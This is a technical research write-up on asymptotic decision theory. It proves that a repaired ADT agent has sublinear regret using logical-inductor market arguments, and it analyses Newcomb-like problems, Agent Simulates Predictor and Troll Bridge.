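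The theorem does not require, as Conjecture 1 does, that every embedder be regret-free, so it can apply even to the evil problem with two boxes. In that problem, the argmax agent with the right embedder expects only about 5 dollars, and ADT collects about the same when it follows that embedder. The gap is close to zero, and the embedder passes the CDT=EDT filter. But the theorem guarantees only that ADT does as well as this argmax agent. Always taking the blank box would earn about a hundred times as much.

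Diffractor took the comparison of the two values from Demski, who argued that they should be equal for a rational agent. In *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)*, abramdemski (2018) found "implementability" the hardest of that argument's assumptions to accept. This is the assumption that an agent can carry out a randomized strategy without interference.

### The proof

We can split the regret in a single round into three parts:

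$$\big[E_t(\mathrm{am}^E_t)-\mathbb{E}_t(E_t(\mathrm{am}^E_t))\big]+\big[\mathbb{E}_t(E_t(\mathrm{am}^E_t))-\mathbb{E}_t(U_t)\big]+\big[\mathbb{E}_t(U_t)-U_t\big]$$

The learning conditions make the two outer parts average out to zero. Let $v_t = \mathbb{E}_t(E_t(\mathrm{am}^E_t))$ be the promise of the true environment. It is then enough to show that, for any $\varepsilon>0$, $v_t$ exceeds the expected real payoff $\mathbb{E}_t(U_t)$ by more than $\varepsilon$ in only finitely many rounds.

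Diffractor first proves a lemma that splits an expectation over mutually exclusive events. The agent follows exactly one embedder in each round, so

$$\mathbb{E}_t(U_t)\approx\sum_{F\in\mathcal{L}}\mathbb{P}_t(S^F_t)\cdot\mathbb{E}_t(U_t\mid S^F_t)$$

where $\approx$ means that the difference goes to zero. In ordinary probability theory this is an identity, but market prices satisfy it only in the limit. By the definition of conditional expectation, each term on the right is the price of a share that pays $U_t$ if the agent follows $F$ and nothing otherwise. One share of each kind provably pays the same in total as one share in $U_t$. If the prices differed by a fixed amount again and again, a trader could buy the cheaper side, sell the dearer one and keep the difference. The general result is a theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues called "affine provability induction", which applies to bundles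 whose total number of shares stays below some fixed bound.

Now suppose that $v_t$ exceeds $\mathbb{E}_t(U_t)$ by more than $\varepsilon$ infinitely often. Let $n$ be the number of embedders on the list. An embedder is "live" in a round if the agent follows it with probability above $\varepsilon/2n$, so the embedders that aren't live have a total probability of at most $\varepsilon/2$. An embedder "clearly fails" a filter if its weighted gap is at least twice the threshold. We need this margin because a trader's orders must vary continuously with prices, so it can't react to a gap that is barely above the threshold.

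**A live embedder clearly fails, and $v_t>\varepsilon/2$.** The failing embedder $F$ has a score of 0, while the true environment passes both filters and scores close to $v_t$. The agent therefore won't follow $F$, yet the market gives a probability above $\varepsilon/2n$ to the agent following $F$. A trader can sell shares in that event at that price and never has to pay out. If this case occurred infinitely often, the trader's profits would grow without limit, so it occurs only finitely often.

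**A live embedder clearly fails, and $v_t\le\varepsilon/2$.** Payoffs are never negative, so $v_t$ can exceed $\mathbb{E}_t(U_t)$ by at most $\varepsilon/2$. This contradicts the supposition.

**No live embedder clearly fails.** All but finitely many of the bad rounds must be of this kind. In these rounds we can work from the expected real payoff to the promise of the true environment, with each sum running over the live embedders:

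$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}_t(U_t)&\gtrsim\sum_{F}\mathbb{P}_t(S^F_t)\cdot\mathbb{E}_t(U_t\mid S^F_t)\\
&\approx\sum_{F}\mathbb{P}_t(S^F_t)\cdot\mathbb{E}_t\big(F_t(\mathrm{ADT}_t)\mid S^F_t\big)\\
&\approx\sum_{F}\mathbb{P}_t(S^F_t)\cdot\mathbb{E}_t\big(F_t(\mathrm{am}^F_t)\big)\\
&\gtrsim\sum_{F}\mathbb{P}_t(S^F_t)\cdot v_t\ \ \ge\ \ v_t-\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}
\end{aligned}$$

The lemma gives the first line, in which we also drop the embedders that aren't live. The reality filter gives the second line and the CDT=EDT filter gives the third. Each replacement adds an error of at most $2\delta_t$ or $2\eta_t$ per embedder, so the total error is at most $2n(\delta_t+\eta_t)$, which goes to zero.

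The step to the last line uses the agent's optimism. If a live embedder promised clearly less than the true environment, the agent would not follow it, and a trader could again profit by selling shares in the event that it did. So in all but finitely many rounds, every live embedder promises at least about $v_t$. The live embedders have a total probability of about $1-\varepsilon/2$ or more, and $v_t$ is at most 1, which gives the final inequality. The shortfall is therefore at most $\varepsilon/2$ plus an error that goes to zero. This contradicts the assumption that it exceeds $\varepsilon$ infinitely often, which proves the theorem.

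Applying this chain to the original ADT in chicken shows where its loss arises. The first two sums each equal $0.9\times0.81+0.1\times0=0.729$, and the third equals $0.9\times0.81+0.1\times0.81=0.81$. The step from the second sum to the third needs the CDT=EDT filter, which the original agent lacks.

The proof uses only a small part of the reality filter, namely the term for the rounds in which the agent follows the embedder under test. Diffractor noted that this term and the CDT=EDT filter can be merged into a single test:

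$$\mathbb{P}_t(S^E_t)\cdot\Big|\,\mathbb{E}_t\big(E_t(\mathrm{am}^E_t)\big)-\mathbb{E}_t\big(U_t\mid S^E_t\big)\Big|<\delta_t$$

An embedder passes if an agent that follows it gets roughly what it predicted. This condition is enough for sublinear regret. Diffractor still saw a use for the full reality filter, because that filter can also rule out an embedder for wrong predictions about rounds in which the agent follows a different one.

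### Obstacles to a growing list

A finite list must contain a true environment from the start. Diffractor hoped for a stronger theorem, in which the list grows slowly and the agent eventually learns to act well in any sufficiently nice computable environment. Several steps of the proof are obstacles to this extension.

The lemma fails because the bundle of shares contains one share for each embedder. The bundle grows with the list of embedders, so affine provability induction no longer applies.

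The argument that the agent soon stops following failed embedders breaks down too. Each sale brings in about $\varepsilon/2n$, which shrinks as $n$ grows. Suppose the list gains one embedder per round and the market makes the mistake only in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The trader's total income is then $\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\big(1+\frac12+\frac14+\dots\big)=\varepsilon$, and a finite profit doesn't contradict the definition of a logical inductor. Diffractor suspected that a different argument would work, showing how to exploit the market unless the *total* probability of all clearly failing embedders goes to zero.

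The two filter steps have a combined error of up to $2n(\delta_t+\eta_t)$. With one new embedder per round, the thresholds must shrink faster than $1/t$ for this error to vanish. But if they shrink too fast, the true environment will fail the filters, so the list of embedders can't grow quickly.

Diffractor considered the largest obstacle to be guaranteeing that the true environment passes the reality filter. The betting argument shows that the true environment's weighted gap goes to zero, which is enough for any fixed threshold, though Diffractor had not checked the proof carefully. With shrinking thresholds, the gap must go to zero faster than the threshold. Diffractor tried to prove a particular rate and failed, and the rate might be uncomputably slow. A longer list makes the problem worse and may undermine the proof that the gap goes to zero.

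This difficulty already affects the theorem for finite lists. The thresholds have to shrink, but nobody knows how to choose a schedule that the true environment is sure to meet. One can't observe the gap and then pick a slower schedule, because the thresholds are part of the agent's program, and changing them changes both the agent's behavior and the gap. The theorem therefore assumes that the true environment passes, which assumes away much of the difficulty of learning which model is right.

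The later theory of Oesterheld and colleagues handles an infinite list of hypotheses with a more lenient test. Each hypothesis recommends an action and promises a payoff. If it keeps promising more than the agent expects to get, the agent must try its recommendations again and again, and may go on rejecting it only if the payoffs in these trials fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit. A hypothesis that promises slightly too little therefore passes the test. For example, suppose an option pays 1 or 0 according to an unpredictable binary digit of pi. A hypothesis that promises 0.49 for this option will build up an ever larger surplus, however noisy the individual results are. ADT's filters, by contrast, penalize gaps in either direction and become stricter over time. The drawback of the later theory is that the agent has to take the recommended actions to test them,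 and ADT was designed to avoid such exploration.

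## What the theorem is worth on problems like Newcomb's

The theorem guarantees that ADT does as well as an argmax agent with a suitable embedder, but it doesn't guarantee that the argmax agent itself does well. This matters in Newcomb's problem, the standard case in which CDT and EDT disagree. A transparent box holds 1,000 dollars, and an opaque box holds either a million dollars or nothing. You can take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it expected you to one-box. Whatever the opaque box holds, taking both brings 1,000 dollars more, so CDT recommends two-boxing. EDT recommends one-boxing, because learning that you one-box is good evidence that the million is there.

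The only comment under *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* expresses doubt that the guarantee is worth much. Demski evidently wrote it, since the writer mentions having proved that CDT equals EDT in a certain setting.

### Does the repaired ADT improve on LIDT?

Demski knew of no example in which the repaired ADT does better than LIDT, and sketched a reason. LIDT chooses by the inductor's conditional expectations, and these can themselves serve as an embedder. Let $A_t$ be the agent's action, and let

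$$L_t(a)=\mathbb{E}_t(U_t\mid A_t=a)$$

This embedder passes both filters almost by definition. It returns exactly what the inductor expects in reality for every action, and its promise is the conditional value of the best action.

Now take any other embedder $F$ that passes both filters and that the agent follows fairly often. If $F$ recommends action $b$, then

$$\mathbb{E}_t\big(F_t(\mathrm{am}^F_t)\big)\approx\mathbb{E}_t\big(F_t(\mathrm{ADT}_t)\mid S^F_t\big)\approx\mathbb{E}_t(U_t\mid S^F_t)\approx L_t(b)\le\max_a L_t(a)$$

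The first step follows from the CDT=EDT filter, and the second from the reality filter. The third assumes that following $F$ gives no more evidence about the payoff than taking $b$ does. This can fail if several embedders recommend $b$ and the environment responds differently depending on which one the agent follows. When the assumption holds, $F$'s predicted payoff can't be higher than $L$'s, so an agent that seeks the highest predicted payoff may as well follow $L$, as LIDT does.

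The derivation doesn't cover embedders that the agent almost never follows, because the filters have almost no effect on them. If $L$ undervalues an action, as it does under the futarchy hack, ADT can still follow an accurate embedder that predicts higher utility. Once ADT has followed that embedder often enough, $L$ also values the action correctly, and Demski's argument applies again.

ADT's advantage therefore lies in how it escapes bad conditional expectations. LIDT has to try every action at random, whereas ADT tries a neglected action only when some embedder on its list gives that action a higher expected value. It never has a reason to try an action that every embedder rates as disastrous. But once the agent regularly acts on an embedder, that embedder's estimates can't stay above those of $L$.

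The repair improves on the original ADT, and not only in chicken. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a choice between a sure 0.5 and an option that pays 1 if the agent's program takes the sure 0.5, and nothing otherwise, so no agent can ever collect the 1. They don't apply this problem to ADT, but the method used for chicken carries over. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent takes the second option. An embedder that plugs in an action while holding the program's choice fixed predicts a payoff of $1-p$ for this option, while an accurate embedder predicts 0.5. The original ADT accepts both and settles at $p=0.5$, where the predictions are equal, so its average payoff is 0.25. In the repaired version, the misleading embedder has a weighted gap of $p(1-p)$, and the agent follows it in only about $\eta/2$ of the rounds, where $\eta$ is the threshold. The agent's average payoff approaches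 0.5. LIDT also learns to take the sure 0.5, as we would expect from Demski's argument.

### When the agent can out-think the predictor

Demski's second objection is that the argmax agent is a poor standard. In Newcomb's problem it two-boxes if the predictor can't foresee the agent's exploration, for example because the predictor uses the same logical inductor as the agent. Diffractor's September post had treated a problem of this kind, Agent Simulates Predictor, as one of ADT's successes. Action 1 corresponds to one-boxing and action 2 to two-boxing. In millions of dollars, the payoff is

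$$U_t=\mathbb{P}_t(A_t=1)+0.001\cdot\mathbf{1}[A_t=2]$$

The agent gets a million dollars times the inductor's probability that it will take action 1, plus 1,000 dollars if it takes action 2.

LIDT learns about the two actions partly from its exploration steps. Suppose it takes action 1 in most rounds, so the predictor pays out nearly the full million. In the rare rounds when it explores action 2, the predictor doesn't foresee this and pays as much as usual, so the agent gets 1,000 dollars extra. It therefore learns to take action 2 more often. As the predicted chance of action 1 falls, so does the payment, but action 2 always yields 1,000 dollars more than action 1. The agent ends up taking action 2 in almost every round, for little more than 1,000 dollars. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* gives the same analysis, and adds that a stronger predictor, which could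 foresee the exploration steps, would reward the agent for exploring the equivalent of action 1, so the agent would learn to prefer it.

The September ADT avoids this loss by plugging in whole strategies. In the embedder we can call responsive, the predictor responds to whichever strategy we plug in. "Always take action 1" is easy to predict, so it earns $1,000,000, while "always take action 2" earns $1,000. The argmax agent for this embedder therefore copies the first strategy. If ADT learns to follow this embedder, it takes action 1 every time and gets the $1,000,000.

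The October post doesn't return to this problem, so the following calculation is not Diffractor's. Suppose the list also contains a fixed embedder, in which the predictor goes on predicting the ADT agent whatever action we plug in. These two embedders resemble the copy and delusion embedders in chicken, and both match reality when we plug in ADT itself. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent takes action 1. The responsive embedder promises 1 for action 1, and the fixed embedder promises $p+0.001$ for action 2. (Payoffs should not exceed 1, but rescaling them would change little.)

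The September agent follows the responsive embedder when $p$ is below 0.999 and the fixed one when $p$ is above 0.999. It therefore settles at $p=0.999$ and earns 999,001 dollars on average.

The CDT=EDT filter changes this. When the agent follows the responsive embedder and takes action 1, the predictor still knows only $p$, so the payoff is $p$ instead of the promised 1. The weighted gap is $p(1-p)$, which is small only if $p$ is close to 0 or 1. The fixed embedder has no gap at all, because it promises $p+0.001$ and the agent gets exactly that. The two embedders score equally when

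$$1-\frac{p(1-p)}{\eta}=p+0.001$$

For thresholds $\eta$ well below 1, the solution $p$ is just below $\eta$. At a threshold of 0.05, the agent takes action 1 in about 5% of rounds and earns about 51,000 dollars on average. As the threshold goes to zero, its average earnings fall to 1,000 dollars.

With a predictor that foresees each action, the gaps change places:

| | Predictor knows only $p$ | Predictor foresees the action |
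|---|---|---|
| Weighted gap of the responsive embedder | $p(1-p)$ | 0 |
| Weighted gap of the fixed embedder | 0 | $p(1-p)$ |
| Action in nearly all rounds | 2 | 1 |
| Average payoff in the limit | 1,000 dollars | 1,000,000 dollars |

Chicken belongs with the second column, because the twin always follows the same embedder as the agent. The filter favors embedders whose predictions come true in the rounds when the agent acts on them, so the agent two-boxes against a weak predictor.

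The theorem holds in both columns. Against the weak predictor, the fixed embedder is a true environment whose argmax agent always takes action 2, and ADT does as well as that agent. But an agent that always took action 1 would earn the million, which is why Demski preferred to measure regret against other agents more generally, as the original ADT paper had done.

If the fixed embedder is not on the list, always taking action 1 can be stable. At $p=1$ the responsive embedder has no gap, and the agent keeps getting the million it expects. The responsive embedder then counts as a true environment partly because the agent is already following it. Whether the theorem's condition holds can depend on the agent's own behavior as well as on the problem.

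Demski had considered this outcome a year earlier. *Where does ADT Go Wrong?* suggests that ADT solves Agent Simulates Predictor only because it assumes it can get another agent's reward by copying that agent's strategy. If so, a fix that made ADT more realistic would probably make it fail on this problem. Demski then doubted this explanation, arguing that the embedder, not the copying, was at fault in chicken. The calculation above supports the original prediction that a fixed ADT would fail, at least when the list contains the fixed embedder.

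*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar pattern in programs that learn the values of actions from rewards. In its version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the learner's probabilities but not its final choice. If the learner one-boxes with probability $p$, then one-boxing pays 10 with probability $p$ and otherwise nothing. Two-boxing pays 5 more on average, whatever $p$ is. If a learner keeps exploring and its behavior converges, it must converge to two-boxing, which earns 5, although always one-boxing would earn 10. If it doesn't explore forever, it can also settle on one-boxing, because it may never find out that two-boxing pays more. ADT does not explore, but a fixed embedder lets it calculate what exploration would reveal.

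An agent can avoid the trap by choosing a policy instead of a single action. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), the agent chooses its probability of one-boxing, and the predictor's forecast depends on that probability. With full information about the rewards, the agent finds the best policy, which is to one-box if the predictor's accuracy is above 0.55. The responsive embedder treats strategies similarly, but ADT must also learn whether to trust that embedder.

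### When do CDT and EDT agree?

Demski's argument that CDT equals EDT represents a decision as a Bayes net, a diagram in which arrows show what directly influences what. The agent first chooses a mixed strategy, meaning a probability for each action, and the strategy then produces an action. The two main conditions are that the agent knows its own mixed strategy and that it can randomize with nothing except the strategy influencing which action results. The argument also requires that every action have some chance of occurring and that the arrows fit the agent's probabilities.

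Under these conditions, anything correlated with the action before the action happens is correlated with it only through the strategy. An agent that knows its strategy therefore learns nothing more about such things from its action, so conditioning on the action gives the same result as plugging it in. LIDT meets the first condition in the long run, since a logical inductor learns accurate probabilities for the agent's own actions.

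Agent Simulates Predictor satisfies the conditions if we treat the inductor's probability as the mixed strategy. Given $p$, both theories assign action 2 a value 1,000 dollars higher than action 1, and an agent following either theory loses the million. CDT and EDT can therefore agree and still lead to a bad result. A predictor that foresees each action violates the second condition, because it reacts to the result of the agent's randomization.

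A commenter raised another difficulty with this condition. Suppose two copies of a deterministic agent are placed far apart, given the same information and each asked to choose an action. A rational agent that is unsure what the copies will do should still believe that their actions match. But the first copy's action can't be both a cause and an effect of the second's. Demski replied that "CDT" in the argument includes a logical kind of causation, under which an agent should think of itself as controlling a perfect copy. The copy embedder in chicken relies on the same assumption. This broader notion of causation makes agreement possible, but it gives "CDT" a much wider meaning than the one under which it recommends two-boxing.

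Demski, writing as abramdemski, also argued from learning that an agent's beliefs about what its actions would lead to should not contain errors that experience could systematically correct. Suppose an agent wins a game by choosing the opposite side of a coin from its opponent, who sees the agent's choice before choosing. The agent always loses. A CDT agent may still learn that the side it didn't choose would have won each time. It then chooses unpredictably, values each side at 0.5, and turns down an offer of 0.25 not to play. Its past losses show that playing is worth 0, so it could correct the error.

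This argument applies only to actions that the agent continues to take. In XOR Blackmail, a reliable predictor sends you a letter asking for money only if exactly one of two things is true: a disaster has struck your house, or you will pay. EDT pays, because paying is evidence that there is no disaster. CDT refuses, because paying can't undo a disaster. Each agent correctly forecasts the result of its own action and never sees the result of the other action, so experience corrects neither agent. The CDT=EDT filter also doesn't apply to actions that the agent never takes. Demski suspected that XOR Blackmail belongs to a separate class of problems, in which an agent should choose its policy before seeing the letter. By January 2019 Demski had moved away from the view that CDT equals EDT, partly because the arguments for it all seemed to require that every action have nonzero probability.

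A related dispute arose in 2025 over real prediction markets. The blogger Dynomight argued that bets conditional on a decision don't show what the decision would cause, and *futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* described such markets as a form of EDT. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson replied that the bias arises when new information can influence the decision after the market has set its prices, and that a well-designed market can avoid this.

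### Troll Bridge

Demski's remaining concern was that LIDT can do badly when the environment reacts to the agent's randomizing. The example is the Troll Bridge problem, which *Troll Bridge* explains and credits mainly to Sam Eisenstat. An agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge safely and 0 for not crossing. A troll blows up the bridge, for a payoff of −10, if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason". For LIDT, exploration counts as a dumb reason. An inconsistency in the agent's logic also counts, but we can ignore that here. It seems that the agent should cross whenever it isn't exploring.

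Let $X$ be the statement that crossing leads to a payoff of −10. The agent can reason as follows:

1. Suppose $X$ is provable. The agent will find the proof and conclude that crossing is worse than staying.
2. If it crosses anyway, it must be exploring.
3. The troll then blows up the bridge, so $X$ is true.

The agent has now proved that if $X$ is provable, $X$ is true. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, a formal system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement itself. So $X$ is provable, and the agent refuses to cross. It would refuse even if the explosion lowered its utility by only 0.000001, because it is certain of the explosion and doesn't weigh the risk. An LIDT agent may cross safely for a long time, then find the proof and never choose to cross again.

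Diffractor examined the first step in *passing troll bridge* (2018). In a standard logical inductor, a proof of $X$ lets traders bet enormous sums on $X$ without risk, so the agent quickly comes to believe $X$. Diffractor proposed limiting the number of shares a trader can buy at a time. If a wealthy trader starts out betting that crossing is safe, the market may then continue to disbelieve $X$ despite a proof, and the argument fails. The agent appears to keep crossing, but the proof that it does relies on an unproved conjecture about gamblers with unequal wealth. Diffractor called the design "horribly hacky" and expected the true solution not to use exploration steps.

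In *Musings on Exploration* (2018), Diffractor argued that Troll Bridge is an unfair test because the troll specifically punishes randomized experiments, which are one of the main ways to find out what causes what. One can design similar trolls against most learning algorithms that explore, and even against a person who crosses just to see what happens. Diffractor still opposed exploration steps because they risk disaster.

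*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021) notes that a CDT agent passes Troll Bridge easily, if "CDT" covers any theory with its own account of what would happen if the agent acted differently. The original ADT is such a theory. It never explores, so the troll has nothing to react to, and an accurate embedder returns 10 for crossing.

The repaired ADT is more vulnerable to this problem, because its new filter makes its decisions depend on conditional expectations again. Suppose a troll blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses even though the agent's conditional expectations favor staying. If $X$ were provable, the conditional value of crossing would fall to −10. The agent could then cross only by following an embedder whose predicted payoff contradicts that value, and the troll would blow up the bridge. The three steps work as before, and the agent learns to stay on its side in all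 but a vanishing share of rounds.
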